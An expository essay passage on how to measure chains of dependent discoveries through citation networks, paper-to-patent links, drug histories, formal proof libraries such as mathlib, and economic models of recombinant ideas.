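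m(1−p) × ln N

steps, plus a constant. References to famous papers barely matter because most famous papers are old, and a chain that jumps straight to an old paper is short.

The longest chain is at least this long. In simulations of up to 100 million papers, it also grew with the logarithm of N, though somewhat faster. If each paper cites ten others, half of them chosen at random, a hundredfold increase in the number of papers adds about 23 links to the chain of most recent references. In the space-time model with D = 2, the same increase makes the longest chain ten times as long.

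The two models also imply different paces for science. The number of papers, N, has grown exponentially for a long time, so the logarithm of N rises by the same amount each year. Price's model therefore adds a constant number of links a year, even as people write more papers each year. In the space-time model, the number of links added each year keeps growing, so the time per link keeps shrinking, which cannot continue forever if each link takes some minimum time.

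Neither model fits real citations closely. Authors in Price's model are as likely to cite an unknown paper from decades ago as one from last month, whereas real authors prefer recent work, so the model probably makes chains too short. When Clough and Evans built a Price network with the same size and average number of citations as the quantum physics collection, the network's estimated dimension was higher and much more variable than the collection's. The space-time model spreads papers evenly, while real papers cluster around topics. How fast chains lengthen as a field grows is therefore still an open question.

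### What a long chain of citations means

Applying 2√N to all 27,383 string theory papers gives a chain of about 330 links in eleven years, or one every twelve days. The formula strictly applies only to the papers between one early paper and one late one, so the real chain may be much shorter. Even so, a chain of 100 links would need a new paper every six weeks. The average citation within one of the physics sections that Clough and Evans studied was to a paper 1.6 years older. At that rate, only about seven links would fit in eleven years.

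The longest chain has so many links because the calculation favours links between papers published close together. The gaps between publication dates along a chain add up to the time between its first and last papers, so among chains that start and end at the same two papers, the one with the most links has the shortest average gap. A long run of quick follow-up papers may have little to do with the critical path. Finding that path would require knowing how long each piece of work took once its prerequisites were ready, which cannot be determined from publication dates.

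In *Order in Innovation*, Ho, Price and colleagues (2023) treat the longest chain as the critical path. They traced the ancestry of eight vaccines through papers, patents and clinical trials, and measured each document's slack as a share of the longest chain. In the network for the Pfizer/BioNTech Covid vaccine, documents that experts had cited in reviews of mRNA vaccines had a median slack of 14 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. This is good evidence that long chains pass through relevant work, but weaker evidence that the work was necessary, because nearly all the off-path documents that Ho and colleagues checked were clinical studies of how common other diseases are and who is at risk. A method that only separated vaccine research from general medical background would have passed the same test.

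The longest chains in the network for Moderna's vaccine include research on liposomes and on modifying RNA, both of which appear in the Nobel Prize's account. They also include early attempts at an mRNA vaccine against influenza, which surely taught people useful things but might not have been necessary for a Covid vaccine. Ho and colleagues also found that the links varied greatly in duration, from 50 to 1,300 days among the early papers behind a smallpox vaccine.

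An author who cites a colleague's latest paper out of politeness can lengthen the longest chain, although copied references cannot. Transitive reduction leaves the polite citation in place if nothing else connects the two papers. Suppose that nine out of ten surviving links are real dependencies and that the errors are independent. A chain of 20 links then has a 12 per cent chance of being real throughout, and a chain of 50 has a 0.5 per cent chance. The true odds are probably worse, because the longest chains tend to be those that false links have lengthened. Authors who divide one result among several papers also add links without adding discoveries.

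Other faults in the data make chains too short. Researchers rarely cite the software, instruments and textbook knowledge they depend on, and Evans and colleagues admit that their own reference list omits much of the work through which Price's ideas reached them. Databases also leave out early years and other fields. The string theory collection starts in 1992 and contains only citations between string theory papers, so a 1992 paper appears to have almost no ancestry, even if it builds on a century of physics. Ho and colleagues stopped adding documents three steps back from each vaccine's approval, partly because the number of documents grew exponentially with every step. Their chains can be longer than three links because the collected documents also cite one another, but older work is often missing.

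These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which are larger, so the depth of a citation network is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many discoveries had to come one after another. Comparisons between fields are safer than the absolute figures, provided that people in both fields cite in similar ways, unlike physicists and patent lawyers, for example.

A better measure would have to sort citations by what the cited work contributed. *Time & Citation Networks* (Clough and Evans, 2015) notes that going beyond transitive reduction would require an expensive analysis of the texts, by hand or by machine. Language models can now do much of this reading cheaply, and could separate papers whose methods the authors used from papers they mentioned in passing. But authors seldom explain what they would have done without an earlier result, so even a perfect reading would often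 leave open whether that result was a strict prerequisite.

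## Tracing chains from research to patents and products

Patents and new medicines give a chain of research a definite end. For example, a heat-loving microbe from Yellowstone supplied a protein that helped biologists develop the gene-cloning tools that biotechnology companies now depend on. Some researchers trace such chains by linking millions of papers and patents, while others start with one finished product and work backwards.

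### How far papers are from patents

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones combined the citations in nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with those in 32 million scientific articles from 1945 to 2013. Madhusoodanan (2017) describes their measure of distance in *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*. A paper has a distance of 1 if a patent cites it directly, a distance of 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on. They measured a patent's distance from the nearest paper in the same way.

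Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation were linked to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents were linked back to a paper. The linked papers and patents were typically two to four citations apart. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite research, and patents on items such as locks and envelopes were the least likely. Patents rarely cited mathematics directly, but many mathematical papers were linked to a patent through other papers.

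These distances are shortest routes, so they understate depth, as shortest routes between papers do. If a patent cites both an original paper and the tenth in a series of improvements on it, the original has a distance of 1, although the longest chain from it to the patent has eleven links.

The timing is also hard to interpret. On average, patents that cited a paper directly were filed about six years after it was published, while indirect connections typically took less than 20 years. Dividing the years by the number of steps would not show how long a step of research takes, because the fewer steps a route has, the longer its average gap.

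Jones concludes that science produces practical benefits in a couple of decades rather than 50 or 100 years. This may be too optimistic for recent work, because the patent data end in 2015 and so cannot include a wait of more than 15 years for a paper from 2000.

The 80 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. Suppose that patents directly cite 3 per cent of papers, and that ten later papers cite each paper. Each paper then has 110 later papers within two citations of it. If patents cited papers at random, the chance that no patent cited any of those 110 would be less than 4 per cent, so nearly every paper would lead to a patent within three steps. Real citations are not random, but in a network this large, several steps can easily connect a paper to a patent that did not depend on it.

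Direct citations may be more informative. Patents that cited research were 52 per cent more likely than others to become highly cited, and papers that patents cited directly were four times more likely to be among the most cited in their field. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more often either very valuable or worth very little. Some of this could be because famous papers attract citations from everyone, including inventors.

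### The most travelled path

Main path analysis picks out one chain from a citation network to represent the history of a field. Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian proposed it in 1989 and tried it on 40 papers about DNA. The method gives each link a weight equal to the number of complete paths that use it. A complete path runs from a document that cites nothing else in the network to one that nothing else cites. If *a* paths arrive at the start of a link and *b* paths leave its end, the link's weight is

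a × b.

In a simple example, a review, R, cites three early papers, A, B and C, and three patents, X, Y and Z, cite R. A is a starting point, so it counts as one path. Three paths leave R, so the link from A to R has a weight of 1 × 3 = 3. Three paths arrive at R and one ends at X, so the link from R to X also has a weight of 3.

Suppose the example also includes three successive experiments, D, E and F, which lead from A to X, and a clinical trial, T, which builds on B and leads to Z. Each new link lies on only one path. The trial takes ten years and every other item takes one.

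| Route | Links | Total weight | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, X | 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |
| A, D, E, F, X | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 5 |
| B, T, Z | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 12 |

The main path is the route with the greatest total weight. Here nine routes tie for it, all through the review, and A, R, X is one of them. The longest chain goes through the three experiments, and the critical path goes through the trial. If the citations stand for real prerequisites, nobody can finish Z in less than twelve years, however quickly someone writes the review.

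Filippin (2021) points out in *Do main paths reflect technological trajectories?* that the search for the greatest total is the same calculation project planners use to find a critical path. Only the weights differ. If the links were weighted by years of work instead of path counts, the search would find the critical path, and if every link had a weight of 1, it would find the longest chain. Another version follows the heaviest link at each step instead of comparing whole routes, but it would also go through the review in this example.

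### Testing a main path on the chip industry

Most people who use main path analysis do not check whether the chain it produces is a good history of the field. Filippin checked this for semiconductors, where the direction of progress is unusually clear. For more than fifty years, engineers have made transistors smaller and fitted more of them on each chip, a trend known as Moore's law. Filippin's network of 1.4 million US patents and 8.5 million citations contained about 14 billion billion complete paths, and 23 per cent of them went through the same citation.

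The main path through this network had 51 patents, dating from 1969 to the mid-2010s. Filippin showed them to five experts with 13 to 50 years of experience. The experts recognised several important technologies but did not think the patents represented the main line of development.

One expert listed fourteen technologies crucial for shrinking transistors. Four of them had no patent on the path, including the MOSFET, the basic type of transistor in modern chips, and the FinFET, a later version with a raised fin. More than 1,200 patents in the network mentioned FinFETs in their abstracts, so missing data does not explain the FinFET's absence from the path. Lithography, which prints the circuit patterns on the chip, was also absent.

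Another expert classed ten of the 51 patents as failed solutions. Nine of these were nearly consecutive, dating from 2002 to 2011. Most concerned the thin insulating layer beneath a transistor's gate. By the early 2000s, everyone in the industry knew that this layer needed a material with a high dielectric constant, but not which material would work best. According to the expert, Intel found it first and kept it secret by continuing to buy the ingredients for all the other candidates, so that suppliers could not guess which one it was. Other companies patented their own attempts, many of which failed.

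This matters for measuring depth because several groups can test different materials at the same time. If each new patent cites the earlier attempts, a search that could have run in parallel looks like a chain in which each step depended on the one before. Filippin suggests that engineers may have learned a lot from the failures, in which case some steps did depend on earlier ones. But if Intel found its material before the others had finished experimenting, the later failures on the path cannot have been prerequisites for it.

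Unimportant patents also end up on the path because of long reference lists. A patent that cites hundreds of others gathers all the paths that arrive at them, as the review did in the example. Filippin looked at 167 patents that appeared on different versions of the main path or had one of the ten heaviest links. The number of citations they made was 6.4 standard deviations above the network's average, but the number they received was only 1.6 above. Patents have no equivalent of the review paper, which brings a field's knowledge together, and most of the 167 with very long lists described small improvements.

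Even with perfect citations, a single path would poorly describe how chips improved. A better chip needs progress in lithography, materials and transistor design, but there is little reason for a lithography patent to cite one on gate insulators. All three are required (an AND constraint), so the slowest branch limits progress, and it may not be the branch with the most citations. A separate network for lithography did not solve the problem. Only three patents on its main path belonged to ASML, which dominates the market for lithography machines.

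Filippin got similar paths with three ways of counting paths and several definitions of the industry based on patent classes. This agreement does not establish that the path was right. Epicoco (2013), in *Knowledge patterns and sources of leadership*, had already mapped the miniaturisation of semiconductors with patents chosen by keyword, and that main path shared no patents with Filippin's.

Park and Magee (2017), in *Tracing Technological Development Trajectories*, start from individual patents instead. They estimate how much of each patent's knowledge persists in later patents, then follow citations backwards and forwards from the patents with the highest scores. For desalination and solar cells, their paths were almost ten times less complex than those from an existing method, and included all the dominant patents, about 20 per cent of which the existing method missed. Finding them all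 is an easier test than Filippin's comparison with experts. If "dominant" means having a high persistence score, a search that starts from the highest-scoring patents will include them anyway.

### Working backwards from one product

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense studied which research had contributed to its weapons. The study, Project Hindsight, traced the development of weapons such as the Mark 46 torpedo and the M102 howitzer, mostly over roughly the previous twenty years. According to Comroe and Dripps (1974), the study concluded that university research had contributed very little, and that the lag between discovery and use was shortest when scientists worked in areas their sponsor had chosen. But it acknowledged that few of the advances could have happened without earlier science such as the discovery of nuclear fission.

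TRACES, a 1968 study for the National Science Foundation, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about fifty years and classed about 70 per cent of the key events as research without a practical aim.

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps then traced the research behind major clinical advances, and judged that 62 per cent of the key articles were basic research. Governments and funders often cited this result to support spending on basic science. In *From bedside to bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2010) tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies, and concluded that the original, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They developed another method, in which they asked specialists to choose the five most important advances and used citation databases to find the research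 behind them. The lag was about 17 years, and only 2 to 21 per cent of the research was basic. They also warn against reading too much into their own figures.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as basic research, but how far back a study looks also makes a big difference. Applied work usually rests on older and more general science, so a study that goes back fifty years will find more of that science, and longer chains, than one that goes back twenty. There is no natural place to stop, since the howitzer can be traced back to metallurgy and gunpowder.

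The percentages don't measure depth. Ten key papers could form a chain of ten steps, or ten groups could have written them in the same year, and the share of basic research would be the same. Measuring depth requires recording which papers depended on which others.

Citation databases let researchers trace far more of the earlier work behind a product. *From Scientific Discovery to Cures* (Williams, Lotia and colleagues, 2015) did this for two new drugs. It started from the references in their clinical trials and applications for US approval, then followed citations back for two rounds.

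| Drug | Use | Scientists in the network | Years between oldest and newest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | Certain cancers | 7,067 | 104 |
| Ivacaftor | Cystic fibrosis | 2,857 | 59 |

The network counts anyone whose paper appears in the right reference list as a contributor, including people whose work the drug's developers could have done without. It therefore doesn't show that the path to a cure "has required thousands of scientists and many decades", as the Gladstone Institutes, where the work took place, announced. The 104 years are only the age range of the papers. Because the network covers just two rounds of citations, the oldest paper can be no more than a few links from the drug, and a single old reference can add decades.

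Williams and colleagues tried to identify the most important contributors by looking for scientists whose papers had great influence within the network, but who were less prominent in other research on similar topics. For ipilimumab, this left 15 scientists linked to 433 articles spanning 46 years. Those articles are a more plausible set of ancestors than the whole network, but there are still far too many for all of them to be strict prerequisites.

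A later project traced five cancer drugs through two generations of citations and collected more than 100,000 papers. The Gladstone Institutes report that only 14 publications appeared in the citation histories of all five. This count can miss shared prerequisites, because the discoveries that all cancer drugs depend on, such as the structure of DNA, are often so old and familiar that nobody cites them any more. The small overlap therefore doesn't show that the drugs had mostly separate prerequisites and that different groups could have developed them in parallel.

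### The shorter history of ipilimumab

A conventional history of ipilimumab has far fewer steps. *Six events that shaped antibody approvals in oncology* begins with French researchers' discovery of CTLA-4 in the 1980s. CTLA-4 is a protein on the surface of T cells, the immune cells that can kill tumours. Because it resembled CD28, a protein that helps activate T cells, scientists at first thought it did the same. James Allison and others later showed that it restrains T cells, and an antibody that blocked it shrank tumours in mice. The company Medarex then made a human version of the antibody, which became ipilimumab.

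A second protein, PD-1, has a similar history. *Study on Horizon Scanning by Citation Network Analysis and Text Mining* lists six milestone papers about the two proteins, and these provide most of the dates below.

| Result | CTLA-4 | PD-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the protein | 1980s | 1992 |
| They show that it restrains the immune system | 1995 | 1999–2000 |
| They show that blocking its action can treat tumours in mice | 1996 | 2002 |

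In both cases, researchers took years to work out what the protein did, but only another year or two to use that knowledge against tumours. US regulators approved ipilimumab in 2011, so the chain of five results from CTLA-4 to the drug took between two and three decades, or about five to eight years per step. Some of that time was avoidable, because the early mistake about CTLA-4 delayed the idea of blocking it, and drug companies hesitated to run trials after earlier drugs that acted on the immune system had failed to help cancer patients live longer.

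Five results are probably too few, since the history leaves out the methods for making antibodies and most of what immunologists already knew about T cells. Still, a historian can explain why each result made the next one possible, and that explanation is missing from a list of 7,067 names. The citation data can also miss results that experts consider essential. For example, the 1995 paper on CTLA-4 was not in any of the clusters that the horizon-scanning study built from citations.

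### The bias of starting from successes

Any study that begins with a finished product leaves out unfinished chains. Suppose that half of a field's research programmes take 20 years to produce a drug and half take 60. Someone who collects all the drugs 40 years after the first programme began will find only 20-year chains and conclude that drugs take 20 years. The bias should be worst in young fields, where slow programmes have had the least time to finish.

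Backward tracing also misses most of the failures. If ten groups try different approaches and one succeeds, the successful group's references may lead back only to work on its own approach. The chain then looks like the work of one group that knew where it was going, even though the field may have needed all ten attempts to find the right approach in reasonable time. Looking only at the chain's depth would make the extra researchers seem useless, although they made an early success more likely.

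Tracing a successful drug's history also can't show, by itself, which earlier results mattered. Every drug that acts on T cells, including those that failed, builds on decades of immunology. Tracing failed drugs from the same period in the same way would help, because a result that appears only in the histories of successful drugs is a better candidate for a real prerequisite than one that also appears in the histories of failures. Williams and colleagues compared the scientists in their networks with others who worked on similar topics, but both drugs they traced were successes.

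## Measuring chains of theorems in formal mathematics

Mathematicians can get a complete record of the earlier results a proof uses by writing it for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Reference lists and the histories of drugs don't show exactly which earlier results a discovery used. Users of Lean, one such program, have built mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

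When Lean accepts a proof, it records every earlier result that the proof invokes. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted these records from Lean's Mathlib library as it stood on 2 February 2026. They found 308,129 theorems, definitions and other items, joined by 8.4 million links. The links include basic knowledge that mathematicians never cite in papers. A mathematician would justify a + 0 = a by pointing to one rule, but Lean also records what it took "+" and "0" to mean. Lean adds 74 per cent of all the links automatically in this way. The record is therefore far more complete than a reference list, but it shows only what one particular proof used, which may be more than the theorem needed.

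### How deep the libraries are

Metamath is an older system that builds mathematics from the axioms of logic and set theory. Its website gave the longest path from 2 + 2 = 4 back to an axiom as 184 layers. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, the Metamath user Anarcocap-socdem (2024) ran the program and got 84. Mario Carneiro, who works on Metamath, explained that the library had changed since the web page was written. It used to derive 2 + 2 = 4 from a construction of the real numbers out of sets. Now it takes their basic properties as axioms and proves them separately, so the theorem has 100 fewer layers beneath it, although the arithmetic is the same.

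The counts for Lean are just as hard to compare. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured a maximum depth of about 300 in mathlib, while Li and colleagues found 84 layers. The deepest chains come from *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to translate a large body of published group theory into Lean. It includes the odd order theorem, which shows that every finite group with an odd number of elements is built from groups of the simplest kind, and the Bender–Suzuki theorem, another step towards classifying the building blocks of finite groups.

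| Graph | Size and date | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath, with numbers constructed from sets | Older version | 184 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath, with the properties of numbers as axioms | 619 theorems, April 2024 | 84 |
| mathlib, counted by Aksenov and colleagues | 463,661 items, October 2025 | About 300 |
| mathlib, counted by Li and colleagues | 308,129 items, February 2026 | 84 |
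| mathlib, counting whole files instead of single items | 7,563 files, February 2026 | 153 |
| Odd order theorem, leaving out mathlib | 2026 | 430 |
| Bender–Suzuki theorem, leaving out mathlib | 30,298 items, 2026 | 458 |

For comparison, *A language for mathematical knowledge management* (2008) reports that the longest chain in a database of textbook definitions had 32 links.

Growth can't explain the difference between 300 and 84, because the library with a depth of 300 is the earlier one. Aksenov and colleagues also counted more items than the 351,397 that *TheoremGraph* (2026) found across several later versions of mathlib, so they must have included many that others left out. Long chains may run through those items, but nobody seems to have checked.

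It is less surprising that files form longer chains than the theorems inside them, because Lean imports whole files and the importing file uses only 1.6 per cent of a typical import. If file C imports B, and B imports A, the files form a chain of three even if the theorem that C uses from B does not depend on anything in A.

Half of the items beneath the Bender–Suzuki theorem have a depth of two or less, and only 5 per cent have a depth above 169. If every item took the same amount of work, the parallel speedup could be at most about 66. But the 19 levels from 342 to 360 have only one item each. These items must form a single chain, because an item at depth 360 has to use one at depth 359, and there is only one candidate. Nie and colleagues are cautious about whether they do. For the same reason, every deeper item depends on all 19.

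### Lemmas make chains longer and proofs shorter

Much of this depth comes from how people divide their proofs into lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. Each lemma in a chain adds a layer.

Suppose pressing a button moves a counter forward by one, and we want to prove that 1,024 presses move it forward by 1,024. We could prove that two presses move it by two, use that lemma twice to prove the result for four presses, use the new lemma twice for eight, and so on. The tenth result covers 1,024 presses, and each proof takes only two steps. Alternatively, we could skip the lemmas and go through the presses one at a time.

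| Presses covered by each result | Results in the chain | Steps in all the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many as the one before | 10 | 20 |
| Four times as many | 5 | 20 |
| 32 times as many | 2 | 64 |
| All 1,024 at once | 1 | 1,024 |

The first two rows prove the same theorem in the same number of steps, although one chain is twice as long as the other. Removing all the lemmas makes the graph as shallow as possible, but makes the proof about 50 times longer. The difference in length grows exponentially with the number of doublings. A chain of 30 doublings takes 60 steps with lemmas and more than a billion without them. The flat version isn't quicker to write either, since its steps still follow one another. They are all inside a single proof, so counting theorems leaves them out.

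Real libraries behave in much the same way. The current Metamath proof of 2 + 2 = 4 and the 619 theorems beneath it have 12,178 steps in total. If every use of a theorem were replaced by that theorem's own proof, all the way down to the axioms, the proof would have about 5.9 trillion steps. An older version, which included the construction of the numbers, had 26,323 steps with reusable theorems and 7.4 × 10²⁸ without them, according to Metamath. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (Wernhard and Zombori, 2025) treats the whole library as a compressed file, in which each theorem is an abbreviation for a much longer proof. Wernhard and Zombori also had a program choose its own abbreviations for a small part of the library. The graph for a given body of mathematics depends on which abbreviations are chosen.

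Aksenov and colleagues found that the fully expanded length of items in mathlib roughly doubles with each layer, up to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. The text people write for each item stays at roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols at any depth. This suggests that people add a new layer when a proof would otherwise get too long to handle. If so, depth partly measures how much a person or program tends to write in one go.

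The two computer-checked proofs of the odd order theorem illustrate this. Georges Gonthier's team finished the first in 2012, after six years, using the proof assistant now named Rocq. The AI-written version follows the same two books as theirs, almost section by section. In one section it has 80 times as many theorems and definitions as the human version, while in five others it has fewer. The AI version's depth of 430 therefore depends on how the proof is divided into helper lemmas.

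### A second route to the prime number theorem

Even a perfectly divided proof is only one way to prove its theorem. The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x is close to x/ln x when x is large. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896, both using complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. For half a century, complex analysis seemed necessary. Then, in 1949, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs that don't use it. Mathematicians call these proofs elementary, but they are not easy, and many people find the older ones simpler to follow.

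Complex analysis was thus one of two ways to reach the theorem, so it was an alternative prerequisite rather than a strict one. It may still have saved time, since the elementary proof took 53 years longer to find, even though mathematicians already knew the theorem was true.

A library normally contains one proof of each theorem, so its graph doesn't show alternative proofs. The longest chain of files in mathlib leads to Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes appear in the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The chain passes through special functions, measure theory and topology. Selberg published an elementary proof of Dirichlet's theorem in 1949, so at least some of those files are in the chain because mathlib's contributors chose a different proof. The elementary proof might need many more lemmas of its own, so it is hard to guess whether its chain would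 be shorter in Lean.

The odd order theorem also has more than one proof. The Rocq proof uses no analysis, while the Lean proof uses real analysis and mathlib's complex numbers. They also rely on different theorems at one important point. Neither follows the original 255-page proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson, because later mathematicians had found a better-organised one.

### Building on results that nobody has proved yet

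Mathematicians sometimes assume a lemma they haven't yet proved and go on to prove the theorem that needs it. Lean lets users do this by putting a placeholder where a proof should be, and it checks everything else.

In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose members produce surprisingly few different sums when added in pairs. Tao (2023) proposed in *Welcome!* on 13 November that volunteers translate the proof into Lean. They worked from a blueprint, a shared plan that listed the lemmas and the links between them, and finished the main theorem in about three weeks. Tao was struck by how independently people could work. Someone could prove a lemma without understanding the whole argument, and could formalise a theorem before, after or at the same time as the lemmas it relied on.

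Proving steps in parallel can save a great deal of time. If proving A takes a years and proving B from A takes b years, doing one after the other takes a + b years, but doing both at once takes only the longer of the two. If every statement were known in advance, twenty people could finish a chain of twenty one-year proofs in one year.

People can prove a theorem before proving a result it depends on only if they can already state that result, and if the theorem's proof uses the statement alone, not an idea from inside the result's proof. Li and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the links in mathlib come only from proofs, so the later result can be written down without those prerequisites. The other links are to things that appear in the later result's statement, such as the definition of a group, and those have to come first.

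Nie and colleagues measured the gain from running AI provers in parallel on another result in group theory, Glauberman's Z* theorem. They gave the provers correct statements of all the definitions and theorems beforehand. One prover working alone took 51.4 hours, and up to ten working at once took 12.3 hours, a speedup of 4.2. The parallel run processed 46 per cent more text, so some of the extra effort was wasted. The longest single job took 7.6 hours, so adding more provers could not have reduced the total time below that unless the job was split.

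Outside such a test, writing correct statements is a large part of the work. When an AI agent translated ten randomly chosen statements from the group theory literature without any review, only six were right. In one theorem, an agent listed the conclusions among the assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and the mistake came to light only when the result was needed for a later theorem. The statements also couldn't all be listed in advance. The project began with three books, and following their dependencies led to 12 more sources, which supplied two thirds of the pages consulted. All of this mathematics was decades old, whereas in new research people often don't know which lemma they need until they have proved the previous one.

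The Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers took little risk, because a proof already existed on paper. Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem is similar. According to SPP 2026's *Formalizations in LEAN*, it aimed to derive the theorem from major results of the 1980s, which mathematicians accept but which Buzzard did not initially plan to formalise.

Assuming a result that nobody has proved is riskier. Mathematicians did this for more than a century with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the primes. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the best estimate of the number of primes up to x is never wrong by much more than √x. A proof of the hypothesis makes von Koch's result unconditional without further work, but theorems that assume generalised versions need more than a proof of the original.

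Sometimes mathematicians later find a way to do without the assumption. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to work if a generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test whose proof relies on no unproven hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis was therefore not a strict prerequisite for such a test.

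If an assumption turns out to be false, a theorem conditional on it remains correct but becomes useless, though some of the work behind it may still be useful. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumed unique factorisation (the property that a number breaks into primes in only one way) in number systems where it can fail. This made the proof invalid, but Ernst Kummer, who had already discovered the failure, repaired much of the approach and proved the theorem for a large class of exponents.

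Occasionally, relying on an unproven hypothesis carries no risk. Carl Friedrich Gauss had conjectured that class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in certain number systems, grow without limit. Erich Hecke proved this assuming that a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved it assuming that the hypothesis is false. Together the two proofs establish the conjecture without settling the hypothesis.

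### The order of proof and the order of discovery

A graph of proofs can also put discoveries in the wrong historical order. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) points out that even a single paper may present its ingredients in an order that differs from their order of dependence. Over centuries, the order of discovery can be the reverse of the order of dependence. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians did not construct the real numbers rigorously until the nineteenth. In a formal library, the construction comes first and calculus depends on it. Metamath's older proof of 2 + 2 = 4 also depended on this construction, although people had known the result for thousands of years.

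The graph also leaves out whatever led someone to suspect that a theorem was true. In the 1790s, Gauss, then a teenager, guessed the prime number theorem by counting primes in printed tables, about a century before anyone could prove it. His guess gave later mathematicians a definite statement to prove, but no proof of the theorem uses the tables, so the graph doesn't include them among its prerequisites.

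## Models of how discoveries make further discoveries possible

Graphs built from papers, patents and proofs describe existing results. Economists and physicists have also modelled how each discovery makes others possible. Most of their models treat a new idea as a combination of old ones, so the number of possible ideas grows much faster than the number of existing ones. The models differ on what eventually slows this growth, and most leave out the time each step takes.

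### Pairs of ideas

Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, which produces new varieties by crossing old ones. If each new idea comes from a pair of existing ideas, n ideas give researchers n(n − 1)/2 pairs to try. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs, and a thousand give 499,500.

Suppose one pair in a hundred produces a useful idea and a test takes a year. One group of researchers can test every untried pair each year, while another can test at most 10,000.

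| Year | Ideas if researchers test every pair | Ideas if they test at most 10,000 pairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 212 | 212 |
| 3 | 324 | 312 |
| 4 | 624 | 412 |
| 5 | 2,044 | 512 |

The limit makes no difference for the first two years. After that, the second group has more pairs than it can test, so it adds 100 ideas a year and doesn't reach 2,000 until year 20. If its testing capacity grew by 4 per cent a year, its stock of ideas would eventually grow at about the same rate, however many untested pairs it had. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

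The first group still needs five years to reach 2,000 ideas. An idea that combines two ideas from year four cannot arrive before year five, so hiring more testers would not help.

### The best of many recipes

Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, who studied the ages of inventors) allowed combinations of any size in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Their quality varies at random, and people use only the best one they have tested.

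To see how fast the best recipe improves, suppose that people have tested K recipes and the best has quality Z. If the qualities are independent, the next recipe is as likely as any of the earlier ones to be the best so far, so it sets a new record with a probability of about 1/K. Now suppose that very good recipes are extremely rare, so that the probability of a recipe being better than x is e^(−θx), where θ is a constant. Statisticians call this a thin tail. The probability of beating the record Z is then e^(−θZ), and setting it equal to 1/K gives

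Z ≈ ln K / θ.

With K = 2^N, this becomes

Z ≈ N × ln 2 / θ.

The quality of the best recipe is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, N. If N grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity (g_Z = g_N, where g is a growth rate).

Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, which Jones set out to modify, has no combinations. The number of ideas people test, K, simply grows at a steady rate. Steady economic growth then requires excellent ideas to be much more common. Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an idea being better than x is x^(−β). Setting Z^(−β) equal to 1/K gives Z ≈ K^(1/β), so

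g_Z = g_K / β.

If β is 2, testing 4 per cent more ideas each year raises productivity by 2 per cent a year. With a thin tail, the same 4 per cent would raise productivity by a constant amount each year, so the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. Doubling the quality of the best idea would require squaring the number of ideas tested. In Jones's model, the number of combinations grows fast enough to make up for this.

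The result is sensitive to the shape of the tail, however, as Jones shows for several standard distributions.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 2^N recipes grows roughly with | Productivity growth if N grows at a steady rate g |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log N | Falls towards zero |
| Normal | √N | g/2 |
| Exponential | N | g |
| Lognormal | e^√N | Keeps accelerating |
| Pareto | 2^(N/β) | Keeps accelerating, even faster |

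Jones's main evidence against Kortum's version comes from patents. Suppose an idea earns a patent if it beats every earlier one. In Kortum's model, the number of patents a year is constant, because the chance that a new idea sets a record falls as fast as the number of new ideas rises. In Jones's model, the number of patents grows exponentially. According to Jones (2021), an earlier version of the paper, US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum expected. But in 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000, including those to foreign inventors. If Kortum's model were right, a rise this large should have made the US economy grow about eight times as fast. Changes in patent law explain some of the recent increase, but patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of those changes.

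This is reasonable evidence that the number of new ideas is rising, but weak evidence about combinations. Patent offices grant patents to inventions for being new, and most of these inventions are not the best of their kind.

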